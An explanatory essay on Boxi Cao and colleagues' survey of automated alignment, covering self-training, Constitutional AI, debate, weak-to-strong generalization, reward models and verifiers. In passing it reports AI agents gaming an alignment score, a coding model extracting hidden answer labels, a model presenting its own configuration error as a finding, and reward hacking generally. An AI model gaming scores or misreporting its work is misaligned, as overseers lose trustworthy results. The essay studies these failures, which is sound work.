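# Boxi Cao's survey of scalable automated alignment of large language models

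## Boxi Cao and the survey's case for automating alignment

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and alignment, broadly, means getting them to behave as people want. Most of the methods that made these models usable depend on people to write sample answers or mark the better of two answers. Automated alignment is the attempt to align a model with as little of this human labour as possible. In *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024) reviewed methods for automated alignment and sorted them by the source of the training signal.

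Boxi Cao, the first author, received a degree from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications in June 2019. That September he began a doctorate under Xianpei Han and Le Sun at the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory, part of the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His homepage lists his interests as natural language processing, the "knowledge lifecycle" in large language models (roughly, how they acquire, store and lose facts), and alignment and evaluation. The page still describes him as a doctoral candidate, but its latest news dates from August 2024. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) lists him as a co-author at the same laboratory, without the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences affiliation he had as a student. That would fit a finished doctorate, though the paper gives no job titles. The entry *Boxi Cao* in the publication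 database csauthors lists at least 26 papers from 2021 to 2025, including one from October 2025 on safety failures in reasoning models. No statements by Cao on AI risk or governance turned up outside his technical papers.

The survey has thirteen authors, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, its university and Alibaba. Cao, Keming Lu and Xinyu Lu share equal credit as main contributors. Cao and colleagues posted the first version on June 3, 2024, and revised it on July 17 and September 3.

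### How human judgement enters training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The resulting model holds a good deal of knowledge, but it only continues text. It may well follow the line "What is the capital of Australia?" with four more quiz questions, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web.

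Instruction fine-tuning teaches a model to answer requests instead of continuing them. Developers train the model further on many pairs of instructions and good answers. One pair might combine the request "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sea is salty" with three clear sentences about rivers that carry dissolved minerals out of rocks.

Preference data instead record which answers annotators prefer. For a question about a persistent cough, one answer might list likely causes and explain when to see a doctor, while another confidently names one disease, and the annotator prefers the first. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such records to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score predicting how much people would like it. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the separate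 reward model and trains the language model directly on the records, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

An alignment signal is information that marks one behaviour as better than another during training. It can be a sample answer, a preference, a score, a correctness check or a written criticism.

### The argument from the limits of human labels

Cao and colleagues argue that signals made by hand will run out. Their reasoning has four steps:

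1. Good labels are expensive. Sample answers and preference records both need careful annotators working to a high standard, so every increase in scale costs a lot.
2. The price goes up as models improve. Once a model writes better than an ordinary annotator, that annotator's answers have little to teach it. (The authors cite several studies in which model-written data already beat the work of general annotators.) Developers then have to hire experts, pay more for each label and gain less from it.
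3. Beyond human ability, labels fail at any price. People can no longer write answers that would improve the model, and they can no longer reliably tell which of its answers is better, so their recorded preferences stop reflecting what they need.
4. Developers therefore need a signal that people do not produce by hand and that stays informative as models get better.

Researchers call the difficulty in step 3 scalable oversight: supervising a model on tasks that its supervisors cannot reliably do or judge.

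The point about cost and the point about ability support different conclusions. If labels are merely expensive, any cheaper signal that agrees with them will do, and developers can confirm the agreement on a sample. If people can no longer judge the answers, developers lose that check too, and someone has to explain why the replacement signal still tracks what people want. The argument shows that such a signal is needed, but it does not show that one exists. People can also often judge answers they could not write, as when someone follows a proof they could never compose, so for a while human preferences may remain useful where human-written answers are not.

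In 2024 the claim that models outperform people was largely a forecast. Cao and colleagues noted that models acting as agents still struggled with tasks that take people several hours. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim fairly directly in one field. It uses 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, collected from specialists, some of whom had used AI tools to solve them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers were numbers or other exact results, so grading needed little judgement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the coding tool Codex with web access, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3.

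Chandra and colleagues initially marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected them, the model's answer was right in every one of these cases.

This is strong evidence for the survey's premise. The reference solutions were labels from about the best-qualified people available, and training on the uncorrected versions would have penalized correct answers. But the specialists did recognize their mistakes once a disagreement drew attention to them, so their judgement had not failed altogether. An error that model and specialist shared would have gone unnoticed. The result also depends heavily on the model. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 problems and the open-weight GLM 5.3 solved 21, and an expert would have spotted some of these weaker models' mistakes at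 once. On one problem, both applied formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime unchanged in four dimensions.

Chandra and colleagues have the impression, which they cannot quantify, that current agents lack physicists' "taste" in choosing problems and dwell on details that people find uninteresting. So human labels seem to have failed first for calculations with a definite answer, where recalculation can also settle a dispute and preference labels matter least.

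### Four sources of signal

The authors sort the possible replacements by origin:

- *Inductive bias*: an assumption built into the method lets a model improve from its own outputs alone. A developer might sample many answers to one arithmetic problem and train the model on whichever answer comes up most often.
- *Behaviour imitation*: the model learns to copy another model that is already aligned, as when GPT-4 writes the answers in a smaller model's fine-tuning data.
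- *Model feedback*: another model judges the answers, and the reward model in RLHF is the standard example.
- *Environment feedback*: the signal comes from the model's surroundings, such as a software test that newly written code passes or fails.

"Automated" applies loosely here, since this list includes the reward model. People usually label the data it learns from, but it can then score any number of further answers without them. The authors want to minimize human involvement, but they say that automated alignment does not mean eliminating it completely.

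An earlier survey, *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), divides the field differently, into forward alignment, which is training systems to be aligned, and backward alignment, which is checking and governing them. Forward alignment covers learning from feedback and maintaining good behaviour when conditions differ from those in training. Backward alignment covers safety evaluations, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, inspection of a model's inner workings, and rules from governments, companies and outside auditors. The two form a cycle because the results of the checks change the requirements for the next round of training.

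All four of Cao and colleagues' sources belong to forward alignment, and mostly to learning from feedback. Their scheme has no separate category for tests used only to find out whether training worked. That is reasonable for a review of training methods, but it leaves a gap in the larger argument, because an independent check becomes more important as the training labels become less trustworthy.

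### What the survey means by "alignment"

In their introduction, the authors describe alignment in the usual way, as shaping a model's behaviour to fit human intentions and values, and mention the common goal of "helpful, harmless and honest" answers. A footnote in their chapter on inductive bias gives a much narrower meaning. There they expect a model to keep improving its helpfulness, and write that alignment "represents *the post training process* rather than steering the models". Post-training is whatever training developers do after pre-training.

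By that definition, a model that gets better at adding large numbers has become better aligned. The survey includes such a case, along with many methods for mathematics, programming and tool use. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, emphasize a system's objectives more than its capabilities. In one of their examples, an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun often ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin once researchers had moved it elsewhere. The agent had kept its skill but was pursuing the wrong goal, a problem that a measure of skill alone could miss.

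Cao and co-authors write that inductive bias lets models improve continuously and so get past the limits of human knowledge. This is plausible for mathematics, because a proof is correct whether or not a person could have found it. It is much less clear for intentions and values, which affects how much the survey's claims can establish about safety. A model that learns only from its own outputs receives no new information about what people want, however capable it becomes.

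When a method raises a mathematics score without human labels, developers learn that they can automate part of the training for capability, but they learn very little about whether the model deceives its users or would help with a crime. The survey also covers some work aimed at harmlessness, such as having a model criticize its own answers against written principles, which provides more direct evidence about safety. How much each method's results show about safety depends on what the researchers measured.

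### Who oversees the rules

The authors' account of where automation leads also contains a tension. They foresee AI systems that regulate themselves by predefined alignment protocols and "evolve these protocols autonomously", but two sentences later they insist that human oversight remains crucial to keep such systems within ethical boundaries and social norms.

One way to reconcile these statements is to have people write the principles by which models judge answers, which takes far less labour than judging each answer themselves. The authors similarly note elsewhere that written standards allow oversight at a larger scale than annotators can provide. But this works only while people keep the principles fixed or approve each change. If a system rewrites them, its overseers have to assess the revisions, and the survey starts from the premise that people will find it ever harder to assess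 what advanced models produce. In that passage, the authors do not name any rules that a system must leave unchanged or give a procedure for reviewing changes.

### Models as alignment researchers

The survey closes with what the authors call the most optimistic projections, in which models can do alignment research independently and so improve their own safety. They cite OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment project, a plan for an automated alignment researcher that would leave people to evaluate research proposals instead of generating them. That plan relies on human evaluation, but in step 3 of their argument the authors expect human evaluation to fail.

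By 2026 the projection has partly come true, for problems with a score. In April the AI company Anthropic had nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong generalization, where a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels and should outperform its teacher. The score measured what share of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability a method closed. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 after five further days, for about $18,000. The agents also gamed the score in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and the gain did not carry over to production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

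In an August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the truth). The agents' best training methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on a benchmark withheld during the search. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results. The comparison probably favoured the agents somewhat, because they could repeatedly improve their methods against the benchmarks, while Chen and colleagues describe the human entries as one-shot ideas.

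Cao's later work gives a less favourable picture. Lu and colleagues asked coding agents to build other agents for five kinds of task, and the resulting agents rarely matched those designed by human engineers. One model, GPT-5.3-Codex, extracted hidden answer labels during its run. However, the study's models date from before the summer of 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared.

Research is harder to hand over to AI agents when nobody can score the results. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that even agents with no intention of sabotage could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments. Optimization tends to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Models that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, which would make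 a second model's agreement weaker evidence than a second person's.

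## Signals from the model itself

Inductive bias depends less on anything outside the model than the other three sources do, so it is the hardest test of whether training can continue once people can no longer judge the answers. Cao and colleagues reduce its methods to one rule: "Heuristically transform test-time computation into the model's alignment." Test-time computation is the work a model does while answering, and models usually do better when they reason step by step, try several times or check a draft. Because this is slow, developers can have the model produce a careful answer once, then train it to give answers of that quality directly. In the survey's example of adding large numbers, the model first writes out the steps, then learns to give the same sums without them, then writes out steps again for longer numbers.

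The rule works only if the extra computation improves the answers. The survey lists five assumptions about why it should. The first three concern the abilities of a single model, and the last two concern ways of organizing several copies.

### Confidence as a sign of correctness

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Pre-trained models are often fairly well calibrated under suitable prompts, according to studies that Cao and colleagues cite. If so, a model's confidence can be used in place of an answer key.

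Self-consistency is the simplest use of this idea. Developers sample several chains of reasoning for one question and take the most common final answer. This amplifies whichever answer the model already favours, so it can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample is right with probability 0.6. With three samples, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which gives 0.648. Five samples give 0.683. If each sample is right with probability 0.4 instead, voting lowers accuracy to 0.352 with three samples and 0.317 with five.

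These figures apply to a single question. A model that scores 60% on a 100-question test might always get the same 60 questions right and the other 40 wrong, and then voting changes nothing. When a question has many possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common. If a model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over many different numbers, voting will usually pick the right answer.

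To train on the votes, developers keep the chains of reasoning that end in the majority answer and fine-tune the model on them. This makes the model more reliable on questions it mostly answered correctly, but more confident in its wrong answers on questions it mostly got wrong.

Alignment training can also damage the calibration that these methods depend on. Cao and colleagues suggest that training a model to decline doubtful questions moves probability from weak answers to refusals, and that as the model becomes more confident about the expected format, it also becomes more confident about the content. Repeated self-training worsens the problem because the model keeps learning from answers to which it already assigned high probability, and its samples become less varied. Cao and colleagues propose sampling more randomly or filtering the self-labelled examples before training.

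In a later paper, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used agreement with the majority as the reward in reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose at first but collapsed under prolonged training, because the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earns full reward.

### Models as their own judges

The second assumption is that models can judge, criticize and revise answers, including their own. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses this ability to train for harmlessness:

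1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help with a threatening letter.
2. Developers show the model its answer together with a principle from a short written list, and instruct it to point out how the answer violates the principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat with other principles.
4. Developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on the final revisions.
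5. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices replace human preference records about harm, and training continues much as in RLHF, with a reward model.

People still write the principles, and Bai and colleagues still used human preferences for helpfulness. The method only automates applying the principles to individual cases. A model that misses a violation will leave it in the revision and may then choose the violating response in the comparison.

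Yuan, Pang and colleagues went further in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which one model both answers requests and grades the answers. They first fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B on a small set of human-written answers and examples of grading. In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new requests. The model in training produced several answers to each and scored them out of five using a written rubric. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The improved model did both jobs in the next round. Over two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also became more than twice as long. Since model judges tend to favour long answers, some of the gain may reflect length rather than quality.

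Cao and colleagues warn of a more general danger, reward hacking. The judge's instructions stay the same while training pushes the answers towards whatever scores well, so the model may find answers that score highly without being good. They also argue that this assumption can hold only if the first one does, because a poorly calibrated model makes a poor judge.

### Training a prompt into the model

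With in-context learning, a model picks up a task from material in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. A pre-trained model that would otherwise continue a text often behaves like an assistant once the prompt contains a few sample conversations. But long prompts take a lot of computation to process, and unrelated examples can interfere with an answer.

Context distillation trains a model to keep the effect of a prompt without needing the prompt. The model first answers requests with the full prompt. Developers then remove the prompt and fine-tune the model on the requests and answers alone. The survey's examples include Dromedary, whose developers used 16 handwritten rules to turn a base model into an assistant, and Llama 3, which Meta trained this way to write more readable and better documented code.

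In these cases the signal comes from the model only in a limited sense, because whoever wrote the prompt supplied the standard. The survey warns that nobody fully understands how models learn from prompts, so distillation may amplify biases and errors along with the intended behaviour. If a model misinterprets one of 16 rules, distillation trains the mistake into its parameters, and rewording the rule is no longer enough to correct it.

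### Splitting a task into pieces

The fourth assumption, factored cognition, is that a hard task breaks down into smaller ones that separate copies of a model can do independently. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei built a training scheme on it called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, one copy might divide the review of a long scientific paper into questions about the proofs, the data and the earlier literature. Other copies answer these, splitting them further where necessary, and the first copy merges the results. In the distillation step, developers train a single model to produce the merged review directly, and copies of that model do the work in the next round. If every task took ten calls to the model and distillation lost nothing, one call after three rounds would do the work of a thousand original calls.

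People split the task in the original proposal, but Cao and colleagues think models could begin the process without much human oversight. Splitting could help with scalable oversight because someone who cannot judge the whole review may still be able to check its pieces.

The authors have three doubts. First, finding the right decomposition may be the hard part, as it often is in mathematics, where a proof can become routine once someone has thought of the right intermediate results. The scheme would then distribute only the easy work. Second, errors may accumulate. If each of 20 pieces is right 98% of the time, all 20 are right only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), and distillation would train the model on the failures too unless something filtered them out. Third, some tasks have to proceed in sequence, which limits how much the copies can do in parallel, though the authors consider this a minor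 problem because models are fast. They cite partial successes in summarizing whole books and fixing complex bugs, but say the assumptions are difficult to prove or falsify.

### Self-play and debate

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who has won. Most questions in ordinary language have no such rules, so self-play needs another way to determine the winner.

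One option is self-play fine-tuning, in which a model answers requests that already have good human-written answers. Developers use DPO to train the model to prefer the human answers to its own, then repeat the process with the improved model. The method stops helping once the model's answers match the human ones, and Cao and colleagues point out that it cannot produce anything better than the human examples.

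Debate has no such built-in ceiling. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two copies of a model argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and rewarding the winner in training. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. The survey compares this to Go, where even experts may struggle to tell who is ahead halfway through a game, but a weak player can tell who won from the final board.

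Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two debaters with access to a long story defended opposing answers to a reading-comprehension question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge could not read the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate. The judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive by selecting the strongest of many sampled arguments.

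That experiment tested debate as a way of judging, without training the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates through self-play and found that this also made a model judge more accurate. The benefit seems to depend on whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but its advantage over a judge answering alone was mixed on questions without hidden information, including mathematics and science.

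The reading tasks are unusually favourable to debate because a genuine quotation can settle the dispute. A supervisor facing a superhuman model is more likely to lack ability than access to a document. Cao and colleagues add that adversarial self-play could make agents more persuasive and deceptive.

### The dispute over self-feedback

Most of these methods need a model to notice faults in its answers that it could not avoid when writing them. Two studies in the survey give some evidence that models can do this, finding that they have knowledge they can use to check an answer but not to generate one. Other researchers regard the ability to give feedback as a by-product of following instructions, and on that view it should improve as alignment training proceeds.

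The contrary evidence is strongest for reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 review its own solutions to school mathematics problems without outside help. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. They noted that earlier experiments with better results had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

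Cao and colleagues state the condition for success: revision has to fix more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Take 100 answers, of which 70 are right. If revision mends 6 of the 30 wrong answers and spoils 7 of the 70 right ones, 69 are right afterwards, a net loss of one. The model in this example is twice as likely to mend a wrong answer (20%) as to spoil a right one (10%), and it still loses. With the same rates and 50 right answers at the start, it would mend 10 and spoil 5. In general, revision helps only if

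(1 − a) × m > a × s,

where a is the initial accuracy, m the share of wrong answers mended and s the share of right answers spoiled. At 70% accuracy, m has to be more than 2.3 times s. At 90% it has to be more than nine times s. A better model therefore needs a much better critic, which may be part of why GPT-4 lost ground on problems it nearly always solved.

### Critic-CoT

Boxi Cao helped to test whether training can provide such a critic. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Critic-CoT*, with Cao as third author, trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to examine a solution one step at a time, mark each step as right or wrong, and redo the work from the first wrong step. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written-out reasoning.)

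The training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo criticizes and corrects sampled solutions to problems with known answers. If a solution was wrong, the researchers keep the critique only if it flagged a step and the correction led to the known answer. If the solution was right, they keep the critique only if it flagged nothing. Otherwise they sample another critique. In the second stage, the newly trained critic does the same with its own solutions, and GPT-4 Turbo takes over where the critic repeatedly fails. The researchers then train the original model on the data from both stages.

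They tested the result on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH500, which has 500 harder competition problems. The original model scored 89.6% and 50.4%. Training had already lifted these scores to 91.7% and 57.6% before any self-correction. They also trained versions on only part of the data:

| Training data | GSM8K, before and after revision | MATH500, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
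| Revisions only | 92.0% → 88.2% | 55.4% → 49.8% |
| Critiques only | 91.2% → 91.4% | 52.8% → 55.8% |
| First stage only | 90.7% → 91.1% | 53.2% → 41.2% |
| Second stage only | 90.5% → 91.3% | 57.2% → 57.4% |
| Everything | 91.7% → 93.3% | 57.6% → 57.8% |

The model trained only on revisions lost accuracy on both tests, much as GPT-4 had. The first-stage critic is a clearer example of the condition above. It caught 94% of the wrong solutions on MATH500, but more than a third of the solutions it flagged were correct, and revision lowered the model's score by 12 points.

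With the full method, revision raised the MATH500 score by only one problem out of 500, so almost all of the improvement came from training on critiques. The critic helped more when it filtered out suspect solutions before a vote among 512 samples, which raised accuracy on MATH500 from 65.4% to 68.4%. Some of the skill carried over to other subjects. On AGIEval, a collection of standardized exams, revision raised the accuracy of the model trained on MATH from 59.8% to 63.7%, although the version trained on GSM8K stayed slightly below the original model's 56.6%.

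Zheng and colleagues describe self-critique as relying solely on a model's internal capabilities. This is true when their model is in use, but training it required known answers and a stronger model's critiques. To check that they had not just copied GPT-4 Turbo's ability, they trained another model on GPT-4 Turbo's solutions, and it scored only 90.7% and 48.0%. Copied solutions therefore probably don't explain their model's results, though it may still have learned how to criticize from GPT-4 Turbo. They acknowledge that they do not know how to select valid critiques for tasks without a checkable answer.

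### Self-correction in newer models

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, made self-correction much more effective. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, mainly on whether its final answers were right. The model began to re-examine its steps and try other approaches, though this stage of training included no examples of doing so. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% with majority voting. Pessimism about self-correction based on the models of 2023 is therefore out of date for mathematics, although the training signal was again a check against known answers.

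Models have at least become good critics of other people's work when there is no answer key. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a Harvard working paper that compared AI reviews of unpublished research papers with reviews by well-paid experts. Both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The editors' preference is stronger evidence, because an AI judge may be biased toward AI writing.

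Models find it harder to judge their own work, and greater ability does not seem to fix this. A 2026 study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and that capability could worsen the bias. If a model chooses between its own answers and better human ones, and is then trained on those choices, it could learn to reject the better answers.

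The research group Epoch AI found similar trouble when it gave models tasks from its own work and graded their work by the standard it applies to employees. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, although its own set-up had caused them (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An ordinary check of the work should have caught the error.

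*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the next round included stronger models, but none of the six met the employee standard on any task. The tasks come from one organization, whose staff also set the standard. House style may therefore account for some of the gap, but it would not explain why a model mistook its own configuration error for a discovery.

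Developers have continued to find ways for models to learn from themselves. In Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique people devised in 2026, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could invent a comparable training method. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the agents' best efforts achieved at most 15% of SDPO's gains.

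## Signals from other models and from the environment

In behaviour imitation, a model does not need to detect its own mistakes, provided it copies a model that makes fewer of them.

### Copying a stronger model

Imitation needs many varied requests, and Cao and colleagues describe three ways to have a model produce them. The simplest is to prompt the model with a few human-written requests, such as "Write a polite email declining an invitation", and ask for more of the same kind. A model can also make existing requests harder, for example by requiring the email to suggest two other dates and stay under 60 words. In backtranslation, the model takes text that people have already written, such as a web page about pruning old apple trees, and writes a request that the text would answer. The text becomes the sample answer, though developers may also have the model rewrite it.

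In strong-to-weak distillation, a stronger model supplies the answers or preferences used to train a weaker one. LLaMA-GPT4, a smaller model, was trained on GPT-4's answers to requests from an earlier dataset, Alpaca. For the UltraFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored other models' answers and commented on them. The small model Zephyr was then trained on the resulting preferences with DPO.

Cao and colleagues regard this approach as limited by the teacher. The student is trained to match its teacher, so a perfect student would repeat the teacher's errors too. Developers can train a student to perform somewhat above the teacher's usual level by sampling several of the teacher's answers and keeping those that pass a test, but then the improvement comes from the test. Using several teachers reduces the influence of each one's quirks. Neither method helps the developers of the most capable model, who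 have no stronger teacher to copy, and the survey's argument is about their case.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the opposite arrangement at OpenAI. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise a model more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
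2. They fine-tuned a much larger pre-trained model, the student, on these labels.
3. For comparison, they fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gives its ceiling.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 0.6. A student that copied all its supervisor's answers would recover 0.

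Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own prediction, even when it contradicts the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on these tasks.

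The other two tests went less well. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors were almost useless, though working up through models of intermediate size helped. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This test is the closest to alignment in the ordinary sense, because reward models do the same task.

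Cao and colleagues attribute the successes to generalization from pre-training, in which the weak labels only have to bring out what the student can already do. They cite models that generalize from written principles to suitable behaviour, and from easy training problems to hard ones, but leave open where such generalization stops. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why this generalization may be harder with superhuman models. Their students' pre-training data contained plenty of human-level work, but nobody has written superhuman work to include in such data. Future models will also be good at predicting human judgements, so they may learn to reproduce their supervisors' errors.

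Burns and colleagues' formula is easy to misread when students already have the ability. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a supervisor that averaged 52.6% on five multiple-choice benchmarks. One student, Qwen3-14B, scored 79.4% before any training and 87.0% after training on correct labels, so by the formula it had recovered 78% of the gap before it saw any weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure from the untrained student's score. By that stricter standard, training on the weak labels still recovered 87% of the possible gain.

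The researchers improved on this by filtering the supervisor's labels. A small network takes as input the supervisor's internal activations at the end of each answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They trained this network on a benchmark with known answers, applied it to other benchmarks, and kept only the labels to which it gave the highest probabilities. In six of eight combinations of supervisor and student, training on these labels was statistically as good as training on correct labels, or better. But the filter worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess, so the method needs correct answers to fairly similar questions.

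Theoretical results are mixed. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that the supervisor contributes an easy, specialized skill while the student keeps a harder one from pre-training, which it can forget if trained too much on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had seen something similar in their experiments. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within its first pass through the data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that the student is not guaranteed to converge on the right answer because more data does not remove a bias in the labels.

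Letting the student overrule its supervisor is risky because the student may be confidently wrong in the cases where the supervisor is unsure. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) introduces a measure for these cases. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to identify questions for which the strong model needs no weak labels, but a deceptive model might make the classifier unreliable.

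Anthropic's automated researchers recovered 0.97 of the gap on chat preferences, a task much like the one where Burns and colleagues had done worst. Their best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best made the coding results worse. The near-complete recoveries so far come from small models. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, applied a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models to Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they failed to elicit the larger model's judgements properly.

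### Scores from a reward model

Another model can also judge answers instead of supplying them, as the reward model in RLHF does. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a more recent survey, gives the Bradley–Terry loss as an example of how developers fit one to preference data. It treats the difference between two scores as a prediction of the annotator's choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

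where r_A and r_B are the scores. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log P for the answer that the annotator actually chose. With scores of 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores towards each other. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, so a high score by itself does not mean that an answer is good.

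A reward model's scores are most reliable for answers like those the annotators compared, and training moves the language model away from such answers. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in a thousand, perhaps because it contains an impressive but invented reference. A developer who takes the highest-scoring of four samples will find such an answer among them about 0.4% of the time. With 1,000 samples the chance is 63%, and the overrated answer, if present, will probably get the highest score. Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way over many rounds, so the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, a problem known as over-optimization. Cao and colleagues list several remedies, including retraining the reward model as the language model changes, but regard reward modelling as an open problem.

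In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares answers instead of human annotators doing so. Cao and colleagues cite work reporting that this can match or beat training on human preferences. They also warn that model judges have biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt. Developers can detect this position bias by swapping the answers and asking again.

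A preference for similar models is harder to remove. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark answers to difficult questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

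### Checking answers and checking steps

For mathematics and similar tasks, a verifier that returns only yes or no can replace the score. An outcome verifier checks the final answer, and a process verifier checks each step. Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64, strikes out the two 6s and writes 1/4. The answer is right, so an outcome verifier accepts it, and training makes the model more likely to strike out digits next time. On 13/34, striking out the 3s also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A process verifier should reject the step in both cases.

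Process verifiers need many labelled steps, which are expensive to produce by hand, so researchers have looked for ways to label them automatically. One method generates many continuations from a given step and counts how often they reach the known answer. This costs less, but it measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is valid. In the example above, every competent continuation from 1/4 would end correctly, so the invalid step would receive the highest possible score.

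The remaining form of model feedback is written criticism, as in Critic-CoT. Unlike a score for the whole answer, a written comment can show where the reasoning went wrong. Cao and colleagues consider such criticism underexplored as a training signal.

### Verifier engineering

*Search, Verify and Feedback* (Guan, Liu et al., November 2024), with Cao as fourth author, puts all these judges into one framework. In the search stage, a model produces candidate answers, either token by token or by exploring several branches at each point. In the verify stage, one or more verifiers assess the candidates. In the feedback stage, developers use the verdicts to train the model, or to choose or revise an answer at answering time without changing the model's parameters. RLHF fits easily because the model samples answers, the reward model verifies them, and reinforcement learning supplies the feedback.

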